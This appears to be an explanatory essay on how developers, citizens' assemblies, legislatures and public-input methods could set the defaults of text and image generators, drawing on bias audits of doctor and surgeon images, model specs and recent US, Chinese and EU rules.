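# Steering text and image generators toward socially agreed outputs: the available methods and what each gains and costs society

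## The problem: requests that leave the answer open

A generator is an AI system that produces text or images in response to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate text, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion generate images. Many requests are short and leave out details that the output must contain. Someone who types "a picture of a doctor" has not specified sex, age or skin colour, but the picture has to show a person who has all three. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* that for such a prompt, the model and the people who built it supply the age, skin tone, face shape and expression. A request is underspecified when it leaves open something the generator must settle. A generator's default is what it does when neither the user nor the operator (the business that runs the product) has said otherwise.

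Steering a generator toward socially agreed outputs means setting its defaults by an agreed norm, which is a rule for outputs that a defined group of people has accepted through a stated procedure. Without such a norm, the defaults are whatever training happened to produce or the developer's staff preferred.

Requests can leave the answer open in different ways. "A picture of a doctor" has no single right answer because doctors vary in appearance, though statistics on the medical profession are somewhat relevant. "A German soldier in 1943" also leaves the face unspecified, but the historical record limits what a truthful picture can show. "Should our city expand car-free streets?" combines questions of fact (what happens to traffic, air quality and shop takings) with the question of whose convenience should matter more. A text generator can recommend an answer, set out the arguments or decline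 to take a side, but the user has not said which to do. Political and social questions are common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from a sample of 250,000 conversations, that about 5.75% of American conversations with its consumer chatbot touch on politics, public policy or social issues, while only about 0.01% ask whom or what to vote for.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) separates ambiguous questions, such as which continent is the most diverse, from clear requests with endless good answers, such as a poem about AI. Asking the user what "diverse" means would resolve the ambiguous question. A request for a picture of a doctor is closer to the poem. Asking may not help there, because the user may have no hidden preference, and the generator still has to draw somebody.

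### Defaults in practice

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies how AI research assistants respond to a gap in a request. They can ask the user, state an assumption and go ahead, or go ahead with no sign of having recognised the gap. An image generator that returns a picture of one doctor without comment has done the third, and the user may never learn that there was anything to choose.

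Repeating a request does not necessarily reveal that it leaves the answer open. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with deliberately incomplete descriptions and sampled ten programs for each. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved identically. Audits of image generators also find one interpretation repeated as if it were the only one.

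Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 100 portraits for each combination of six image models, five hospital professions and five wordings, and sorted the results by hand. Every model showed every nurse as a woman. Three models showed every surgeon as a man, while a fourth, FLUX.1-dev, did so in 23% of its pictures. In that model, a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon showed a man 67% of the time and a "beautiful" one 5% of the time. Even for prompts as bare as "a person" or "someone", *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Google's image model mostly drew women and OpenAI's mostly drew men. These defaults did not come from a shared view of what a surgeon or a person ought to look like.

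Skewed defaults do not seem to correct themselves as the technology improves. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four successive versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, using 8,000 images in all. Men made up 77.0% of the people in the oldest version's pictures, 77.3% in the next, 81.0% in the third and 70.1% in the newest. Women hold 48% of scientific jobs in the American statistics but appeared in between 1% and 18% of the pictures of scientists. These are older, freely downloadable models, and a small side test suggested that an OpenAI model was somewhat more balanced, so the figures are weak evidence of how skewed today's commercial products are.

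### How developers build a generator, and where they can steer it

Developers first train a model on a very large body of data. A text model learns to predict how a passage continues, and an image model learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. At this stage the model's defaults come from the data. *Ethical Generative AI* (Peinl, Wagener and Lehmann, 2024) cites an estimate that men make up 62% to 80% of the people in the image data. Developers can therefore start steering by selecting the data, for instance by removing abusive text. The paper adds that the volume of data makes filtering slow and its effects hard to evaluate, so developers put more effort into the next stage.

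That next stage is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or scores. Much of it relies on preference data, records of which of several outputs people preferred. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores new outputs, and use its scores to guide the generator's training. Whoever supplies the preferences helps set the defaults, including ones that nobody intended. Alvero and colleagues had 550 Americans rate faces, and the raters found faces from all 23 generators in the audit more attractive than photographs of real people, although no prompt had mentioned looks. Tuning toward pictures that users like is a plausible cause, but the researchers could not isolate its effect because each new release changes the data, the tuning and the filtering at once.

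Developers also steer models with written rules for their behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These rules can be used directly in training. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the principles and revises it. The revised answers become training examples. A separate model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, in place of the human raters who provide preference data.

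The rules explicitly address requests that leave the answer open. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules into hard rules, which no user or operator can override, and a larger set of defaults, described as a "best guess" for cases where nobody has stated a preference. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith at Anthropic, tells the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. It also sets a default of professional reticence about the model's own opinions on contested political topics, with abortion as its example. Whether a quarrel over street closures belongs in the same class is a matter of judgment. Such judgment now matters a good deal, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives as one reason for the revision that models must handle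 situations their instructions do not address.

Steering continues after training, when people use the product. The operator can give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. In some image products, the system prompt tells a language model to expand a short request into a long description, which may fill gaps the user left. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), "a cab driver" became an experienced driver with golden light on "his weathered face", so the image model received a request for a man. Filters are the last point of control, and they block certain requests before they reach the model or certain outputs before they reach the user.

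Better technology will not settle which way to steer a generator. OpenAI argues that its models' intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is easy to define, but cannot determine which trade-offs between values to make. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, makes a similar argument about bias in its *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*. Without intervention, a system reflects the society in its data, including its inequalities, and deciding whether and how to counteract that requires political and ethical expertise as well as technical expertise.

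### The argument that society has no agreed answer

Peinl and colleagues, who work in business information systems, political science and law, hypothesize that society has no consensus on what makes a generator's output ethically good. They reject the assumption, common in research on bias, that everyone knows what an unbiased output would be, and they offer three main examples of disagreement.

Some German researchers classed ChatGPT's answers on climate protection as politically biased. Peinl and colleagues disagree, because human-made climate change is a well-established finding and 197 countries have committed themselves to limiting it. They also discuss critics who objected that an image generator showed only heterosexual couples for the prompt "happy couple". They say this objection assumes that society would prefer both kinds of couple to appear equally often, whereas any output that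 follows population statistics will show minorities less often, and nobody has settled when that is acceptable. Peinl and colleagues had also thought it nearly common sense in Germany that gender-sensitive German, which replaces the traditional masculine forms with wording that includes women, was desirable, but Bavaria banned it in schools and universities.

These cases are only examples, and the paper contains no survey to show how many people disagree or how strongly. The cases also differ in kind, since evidence can settle whether humans are warming the planet but not how often a gay couple should appear. Peinl and colleagues partly recognise this. Where science has reached a consensus, they would have a generator present it first and give dissenting opinions only on request. They admit that they have no threshold for this, so even if a view held by 1% can wait until someone asks, it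 is unclear whether one held by 5% or 10% can. They also propose norms of their own. They write that equal representation of men and women in well-paid jobs is a proper goal because the two groups are about equally large, but that showing equal numbers of heterosexual and homosexual couples is not. Many readers would accept both statements, but by the paper's own hypothesis, we cannot assume general agreement on either.

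They also don't think that counting votes would settle the question. They cite the Moral Machine, an online game from MIT in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Criminals ranked below dogs in the combined results, which they take to show that a real majority can still reach an unacceptable verdict.

They end with six possible ways forward and a serious drawback for each. The middle column below applies each option to the doctor.

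| Option | "A picture of a doctor" | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse until the request is specific | No picture until the user fills in the details | Poor user experience |
| One standard behaviour | The same default for everyone | Somebody must set the standard. Usually the provider does, and large technology companies lack the moral authority |
| Compulsory personal settings | Each user states preferences before the first picture | Many questions to answer; deeper social division and echo chambers |
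| Country- or domain-specific models | An ethics council for Germany, or for medicine, sets the default | Slower development and compromises that leave many dissatisfied; even one country lacks consensus |
| Deliberate diversification | The generator varies sex and skin colour on purpose | Distorted history, as when Google's Gemini drew Black German soldiers of the Second World War |
| Several outputs each time | A varied set of doctors to pick from | Slower, more expensive and cumbersome for users who do not want variety |

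Slowness and cost are engineering problems that tend to shrink. The objection to a standard behaviour is about authority, so faster chips won't resolve it. This objection also matters most, because the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic amount to a standard set by the provider.

Even if the hypothesis is true, people who disagree about an outcome can still agree on how to reach it, as the losers of a fair election generally do. An agreed norm in the sense used above requires a defined group to accept a procedure, but not everyone has to like the resulting picture.

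### Legitimacy, pluralism and accuracy

Three criteria help judge any steering method. Legitimacy is whether the people affected have good reason to accept how a norm was set, even if they dislike the norm. Pluralism is how far outputs accommodate the different views and values people hold. Accuracy is whether outputs match the facts, including the historical and statistical facts that images convey. A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another, as the doctor example shows.

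First, the accuracy of a generated picture of a doctor depends on which doctors it should represent. *Seeing Is Believing?* compared pictures of doctors in 30 specialties, made with two image generators, with the workforce of the National Health Service in England. The generators drew men 82% of the time, while the true figure was 47%. In the United States, however, *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* reports that women make up 36% of physicians, so most are men.

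How much the choice matters is easy to calculate. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, measure the distance between a generator's output and a chosen target with what they call alignment error:

alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the pictures, qᵢ is its share in the target, and an error of zero means a perfect match. They apply the formula to skin tone, but it works equally well for sex. If a generator draws 82% men, the same pictures have an error of 0.245 against the English workforce, 0.205 against an equal split and 0.065 against the American workforce. An equal split nearly matches the English workforce (an error of 0.002) but overstates the share of women among American doctors (0.039).

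Pluralism can conflict with statistical accuracy. About 5% of American physicians identify as African American, so a generator that matched the statistics would show a Black doctor in one picture out of twenty, and most people who asked for a single picture would not see one. Showing every skin tone equally often would give far more people a doctor who looks like them, but it would also give a false impression of the profession. A single picture cannot satisfy both aims, or even express a proportion, because it shows only one doctor.

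Legitimacy depends on who chose the target. If an engineer in California tuned the output to match the American workforce, it would be accurate for American users, but a user in Nairobi would have no particular reason to accept it. A fairly chosen panel of citizens might vote for the same target. The pictures would be the same, but the people the panel represented would have a reason to accept them.

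Nizam and Davis let the user choose the target instead of declaring one correct. The options are equal shares, real-world statistics for a country or the world, or a custom mix. Their software rewrites the prompt to match and records the choice, which makes the decision visible and open to dispute. They still needed a default for users who choose nothing. In their experiments, the default was worldwide statistics where the software could find them and equal shares of each skin type where it could not.

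## Deciding who settles the norm, and on which questions

Even when users can choose their own target, somebody has to set a default for those who don't. Who has a good claim to do that depends on the question. A panel of citizens could reasonably decide whether generated doctors should mirror the workforce or be half women, but it should not decide how many doctors are women, because anyone can look that up in the employment statistics.

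### Facts, contested values and protection from harm

It helps to sort questions into three kinds. The answer to a question of fact doesn't depend on what people think. A question of contested value stays open even when everyone agrees on the facts. A question of protection from harm concerns outputs that would injure someone, such as a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it.

Many requests, like the one about car-free streets, mix facts and values. If both sides would still disagree after accepting all the same measurements, the disagreement is at least partly about values.

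Agreement is the wrong test for facts because people can agree on something false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, collect evidence that they often do. Typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. A 2019 Gallup poll in the paper's references found that 40% of Americans believe in creationism. Raters tend to approve answers that fit what they already believe, so a generator that learns from their approval tends to pick up their errors. Kazeev and Phan would judge accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests, which check whether claims a model calls 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. A consensus among climate scientists still deserves weight because they have examined the evidence, so their agreement is a sign of what it shows.

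No measurement can settle a contested value, so almost the only test left is whether the people affected accept the norm. Protection from harm is different, because a majority can easily outvote the few who would suffer. Even if most users of an app want it to undress photographs of strangers, the consent that matters is that of the person in the picture. But harm has to be defined narrowly. If it includes every output that offends somebody, whoever polices harm will decide most contested questions.

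Deciding which questions are factual and which are matters of value is a form of power. Some German researchers, as the previous section described, treated a chatbot's answers on climate protection as political bias, although the underlying question was largely factual. An American executive order on government purchases, discussed below, lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of an ideology, although researchers can measure whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently. Developers can make the opposite mistake and present a value judgment as a finding. Whoever classifies the questions should therefore publish the classification and give others a way to challenge it.

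Some gaps in a request can be filled without a norm. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks "Is this contract enforceable?" without naming a country. The model can infer the country from the language or the conversation, though asking the user is better.

### How much support earns a dissenting view a mention

Even when opinion leans heavily one way, someone has to decide whether a text generator should mention the other view. Peinl and colleagues could not say whether 1%, 5% or 10% support should be enough for a view to be included, partly because a percentage means little unless we know whose support it counts.

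The number of believers is irrelevant to a factual question. In the United States, a rule to include any view held by at least 5% of the public would put creationism into every answer about fossils, while a rule based on evidence would leave it out unless the user asked about it. A dissenting scientific view deserves a mention when it rests on evidence that the majority has not explained, even if that evidence comes from a single laboratory.

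Public support matters on contested values, but a single national cut-off has two faults. It depends on where one draws the border, since a view that 3% of a country holds may be the majority view in one town or congregation. It also ignores how much is at stake for the people who hold the view. German Jews make up well under 1% of the population, so a cut-off based on their numbers would drop their position from an answer about whether the law should allow ritual slaughter, a question that affects them far more than most Germans. A better rule would admit a view if it has wide support or if its holders would bear much of the burden of the decision. Applying that rule takes judgment because it doesn't produce a numerical cut-off.

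Mentioning a view is also different from endorsing it. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A text generator can report this as a fact about opinion and add the harms that the World Health Organization attributes to the practice. An image generator cannot do this, because a picture cannot attribute a view to the people who hold it. For images, the threshold becomes how often a minority should appear when nobody has asked for it.

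### Five candidates for authority

The main candidates for settling contested values are the developer, a sample of the public, a citizens' assembly, the legislature, and moral principles fixed in advance. Four questions show how their legitimacy differs: who has a voice in the decision, how much those people know about the question and the system, whether the developer must follow the whole result, and whether someone who objects can get the norm reviewed and changed.

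The best argument for letting the developer decide is that it can do the job. Its staff know how the model behaves, have to write some default before launch, and can fix a bad one quickly. But the public did not choose them, and many people affected by the outputs never use the product. Commercial interest also pushes the developer toward whatever pleases customers. Training on human ratings does not amount to consulting society either, because it follows, in Kazeev and Phan's words, "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample".

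Surveying a random sample cheaply fixes the lack of representation, and thousands of people can take part. But respondents answer on the spot, often about a system they have thought little about. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people may judge different proposals for regulating AI.

A citizens' assembly gives participants more time and information. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear experts, discuss the question and write recommendations. Their conclusions may differ from the wider public's, partly because they have learned things that the public has not. The organisers can also tilt the result through the agenda and the choice of experts.

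Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to put such assemblies at the centre of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. By July 2026 the campaign had launched a white paper, and it then published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations. It scheduled workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign concerns AI governance in general. An assembly on generators' defaults would need a narrower brief and a developer that had promised to act on its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have run trials of public input, which a later section describes.

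Voters can remove legislators, and a legislature's laws bind every developer that operates in its territory. But legislation is slow, and legislators cannot foresee every prompt. A more serious worry is that a government that can dictate what generators output about politics can use that power to stay in office.

Moral principles fixed in advance, such as human rights, protect people whom a vote might harm, but somebody still has to select and interpret those principles. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn that a system built to help people flourish can contain hidden value judgments and push users toward a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. They would spread oversight across many legitimate centres and let users and communities decide which goals a system should help them pursue.

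| Candidate | Who has a voice | How informed | Does it bind the developer? | How people can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company staff and anyone they consult | Well informed about the system, less so about the societies it serves | Only until the company changes its mind | Complaints, public criticism, switching products |
| Sample of the public | The whole population, if the sample is random | Only by what respondents already know | No, unless the developer promises | Another survey |
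| Citizens' assembly | A small cross-section of the population | Well, if the experts are balanced | Usually advisory | Public debate; rarely any appeal |
| Legislature | Voters, through the people they elect | Through committees, experts and lobbyists | Yes, within its territory | Courts and the next election |
| Principles fixed in advance | Whoever wrote them | Depends on the writers | Only if a law or the developer adopts them | With difficulty, by design |

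No candidate does well on all four tests, so there is reason to divide the work. Legislatures, subject to control by the courts, have the best claim to set rules on protection from harm, where a rule must bind every developer. An assembly has a better claim than a survey to settle contested defaults, provided the developer commits beforehand to accept the result. The developer will still have to handle the many small cases that no assembly reaches.

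### When a fair procedure produces a wrong norm

This division of work depends on fair procedures producing norms worth having, and Kazeev and Phan deny that they always do. They write that developers can now train a model to share the values of almost any group, from Silicon Valley techno-optimists to the officials of a one-party state. Some of those values help to keep societies corrupt, poor or unhappy, and a model that reflected them would produce fluent justifications for the practices responsible. Negotiation among everyone concerned might not help, because people with harmful values can use the procedure to endorse them.

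The surveys behind this argument vary in strength. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, but this describes what happens, and many of those respondents may resent it. Stronger evidence comes from Iraq and Lebanon, where fewer than half of respondents call taking a bribe on duty "never justifiable". On same-sex relationships, Kazeev and Phan count well over two billion adults in countries where surveys find a disapproving majority, including adults who disagree with that majority. A generator that followed the local majority might leave same-sex couples out of its pictures.

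Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no vote can lower. Under their proposal, a model should solve the user's problem as competently as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Once it meets those standards, it should adapt to local views, for example on how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

The Moral Machine game, in which players' choices ranked criminals below dogs, looks like a perfect example for their argument, although they do not use it. Millions of sincere choices can evidently produce a ranking that few courts would accept, since a convicted thief has the same right to life as anyone else.

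A democrat can reply that the game was not a fair procedure. The players volunteered, so they represented only the sort of people who play such games. They did not have to hear arguments or listen to a former prisoner, and no law depended on what they clicked. The result is therefore evidence against adding up quick reactions, which is close to what developers do when they train on ratings, but it is much weaker evidence against assemblies or parliaments. Democracies also limit majorities through constitutions that protect individuals and courts that strike down laws, and the losing side can campaign to reverse a decision. People who live under a floor that researchers wrote have no comparable way to change it.

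Kazeev and Phan answer that a legitimate procedure doesn't guarantee good norms, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. History bears this out, including in some countries with working parliaments and courts. They also want developers to publish the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it, which is a large concession to those who want norms settled democratically. Critics may call the floor a Western invention. Kazeev and Phan admit that it comes from a tradition but argue that each part can be judged by something other than opinion: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

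But the floor does not rule out the Moral Machine's error of ranking dogs above criminals. That ranking need not involve a false statement or a deception, and a state could write it into law and apply it uniformly. Kazeev and Phan leave a value to local choice when no outside benchmark proves one side right and neither side breaches the floor. The ranking seems to qualify, and so, arguably, does a default of never drawing a same-sex couple. The objection to both rests on the belief that people have equal worth. No forecasting score can test that belief, so it has to be adopted as a moral principle with its own authority. Many democracies have given it that authority through constitutions that an ordinary majority cannot easily amend.

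### What states already require of outputs

Governments have begun to set norms for outputs while this debate continues. US federal rules cover facts and ideology, European Union rules mainly cover harm and disclosure, and Chinese rules cover all four.

The American rules cover only what the federal government buys. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump issued without a vote in Congress, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This sets an evidence-based threshold for dissent, though the order does not define "reliable". "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or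 ideological judgments into outputs unless the user requests those judgments or can readily see them. A developer can meet the disclosure condition by publishing its system prompt or written rules. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

Officials judge compliance largely from documents. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, sets out the procedure. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. They may also request system prompts, details of filters and the vendor's own bias tests, such as matched pairs of political prompts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation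 can lose the contract. The memo does not define a score that counts as neutral. It applies to image generators only where agencies find that practicable, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Two large federal buyers have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, put its own contract clause into effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed a ban on partisan or ideological judgments after receiving comments on its drafts. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually. The agency may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time, so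 a contractor cannot know in advance which answers will fail. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes its 20 October memo, which states that compliance is mandatory and supplies template contract language.

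In China, the state itself settles contested political values for generative AI services offered to the public. As issued in 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other traits. They also forbid content that incites subversion of the state. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that separate rules have required visible or embedded labels on generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025.

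The Cyberspace Administration of China judges compliance through inspections and campaigns. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that one campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and penalised over 49,000 accounts by September 2026. Its targets included false information, vulgar content, impersonation and material harmful to minors. Chatbot providers responded by tightening their review of training data and outputs. Regional authorities in Beijing have directed platforms to improve their detection of banned material, while those in Shanghai have pushed platforms to audit themselves. Five government bodies also drew up rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and Российская газета's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026) reports that the largest developers had begun to switch off AI characters the week before.

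In the European Union, an elected parliament and the member states' governments make the law together. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the Act's nine prohibited practices. The newest prohibition covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented, and it protects the people depicted regardless of what the user wants. It has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

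Article 50(2) of the Act also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for those already on the market. A regulator can judge compliance by checking for the mark. A provider can also point to the voluntary code of practice from June 2026, which the law firm Cobalt describes as a reference point for demonstrating compliance. Under both the ban and the marking duty, the developer still decides who appears in a picture of a doctor and how a chatbot answers a question about car-free streets.

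## Asking people what they want: ratings, deliberation and AI representatives

A developer that wants public backing for such decisions has to ask people what they want, and the way it asks affects the answer. The table shows how five methods would handle the question about car-free streets.

| Method | What a participant does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between outputs | Reads several answers to the question and picks the best | Preference data for training |
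| Voting on statements | Agrees or disagrees with "A chatbot should not take sides in local politics" | A list of statements with their levels of support |
| Moderated deliberation | Reads a briefing, discusses it, questions experts and completes a survey | Considered opinions on specific proposals |
| Values interview | Explains what matters when advising someone on the question | Descriptions of values, and judgments about which are wiser |
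| AI representative | Briefs an AI agent, which argues with other people's agents | A joint policy |

### Choosing between outputs

Much fine-tuning already relies on people's choices between outputs. The task is easy to understand, and developers can train on the results without having to interpret them. But a model usually writes the candidate answers, which limits what people can ask for.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how narrow the choice is. Most of the researchers work at Meta. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them, with four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers, one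 for each end of a scale of values and a balanced one. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models.

The main results concern two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). An answer scored 0 if it was traditional or survival-minded, 0.5 if it was balanced and 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive. A person's position on each scale was the average score of the answers they chose. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four combinations.

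The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, 20 times each, and used another model, GPT-4o, to place the answers on the scales. GPT-4o had agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive corner, and they matched only 41% of human preference scores.

The researchers got that figure by taking the lowest score the models reached on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% favoured answers more traditional or more survival-minded than the models typically gave. This doesn't mean they disliked the models' answers, and the main analysis excludes every case where someone picked Llama's default. The models' leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival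 values.

The narrow range matters for training because people can't choose an answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple and a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Similarly, a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if every candidate is secular, they can only pick the secular reply they like best.

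A reward model trained on those choices can't recover the missing preference. Suppose it scores a reply by adding points for clarity, warmth and religious content. If neither of two replies has any religious content, both get zero points for it, and the person's choice between them gives no evidence of whether they love or hate religious replies. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Similarly, a rater shown four pictures of male surgeons can reward good lighting but can't ask for a woman.

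Developers usually produce candidate answers by independent sampling, which means giving a model the same prompt several times with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, 15% of four-answer sets produced this way included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival-minded answer. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because a model can vary its wording without varying the values it expresses.

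Generating more answers is a poor remedy, as a rough calculation shows. If each answer had an independent 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four would include at least one traditional answer about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Raising that to 60% would take more than 20 answers per prompt, too many for a person to compare.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer makes others of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Because the model writes all four in one go, it can make each differ from those before it. The share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

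They also tested whether the wider choice helps later training. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with language models, and paired them with three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. For each set, a judge model picked the answers that better fitted a chosen value. The researchers used those picks to steer two Llama models toward that value, and the same judge compared the steered models with the originals.

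With independent samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidate answers came from 21 models. With negatively correlated samples, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, because a model can learn about a value from a comparison only when the answers differ on it. The experiment shows that the candidate answers limit what a model can learn from training, but because software both made the choices and scored the results, it does not show that people would prefer the retrained models.

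Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. By contrast, 115 people supplied all 169,352 comparisons in an older dataset from Anthropic. Two-thirds of Meta's comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with a written reason. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where annotators disagree. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, which makes a dataset of this size expensive even though each comparison costs little.

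### Voting on short statements

In statement voting, people judge rules rather than examples. On a platform such as Polis, participants submit short statements about how an AI system should behave and vote on one another's. The result is a list of statements with each one's support, overall and among groups of people who vote alike. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into technology, gathered principles for a chatbot this way. OpenAI worked with the same organisation on a June 2023 survey that ranked the American public's worries about AI, as Andresen (2023) describes in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

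Voting takes little of each participant's time, and thousands can take part. But widely popular statements tend to be vague. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, quote examples from the Anthropic trial, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who both vote for the second statement can want the AI to give opposite answers about abortion.

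Vagueness results partly from seeking agreement. Nearly everyone would support "Pictures of doctors should be fair", but that wording does not specify whether to show equal numbers of men and women or to match the workforce. "Half of all generated doctors should be women" is clear enough for a developer to follow and an auditor to check, but it would divide voters, so a process that keeps only widely supported statements would probably drop it.

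### Deliberation with briefing material

Deliberation gives people information and opposing arguments before they answer. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on how chatbots should treat their users. They used Deliberative Polling, which surveys participants before and after discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results.

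Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, each country separately and in its own language. They received briefing material, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They then talked in small groups by video and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Software ran the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members and intervening when someone was rude. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys but did not deliberate.

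Several proposals were about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on, which is close to asking who should set its defaults. This table shows the percentage of participants who approved of these proposals before and after the discussions.

| A chatbot should draw perspectives from | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's national organisations, whatever their record on human rights | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
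| The user's national organisations, unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
| International organisations, even where they conflict with local or national views | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |

By the end, majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to reflect national perspectives only within limits set by human rights. This is more specific than most results of statement votes, and it resembles the idea of local choice above a fixed floor. But majorities also approved of international perspectives overriding national ones. The two positions call for different chatbot answers when the World Health Organization and a national health ministry disagree. Participants judged each proposal separately, so they never had to choose between the two.

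The control group makes it possible to estimate how much the deliberation itself changed opinions. The researchers calculated, for each proposal:

effect = (participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before)

Across the 36 measures they compared, the effect was statistically significant on four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. With the usual 5% threshold, about two per country would be significant by chance. One of the clearest effects was in Brazil, where participants turned against chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. Approval of the proposal for national perspectives within human rights rose by 8 to 13 percentage points in every country, but participants' ratings rose significantly more than the control group's only in Spain.

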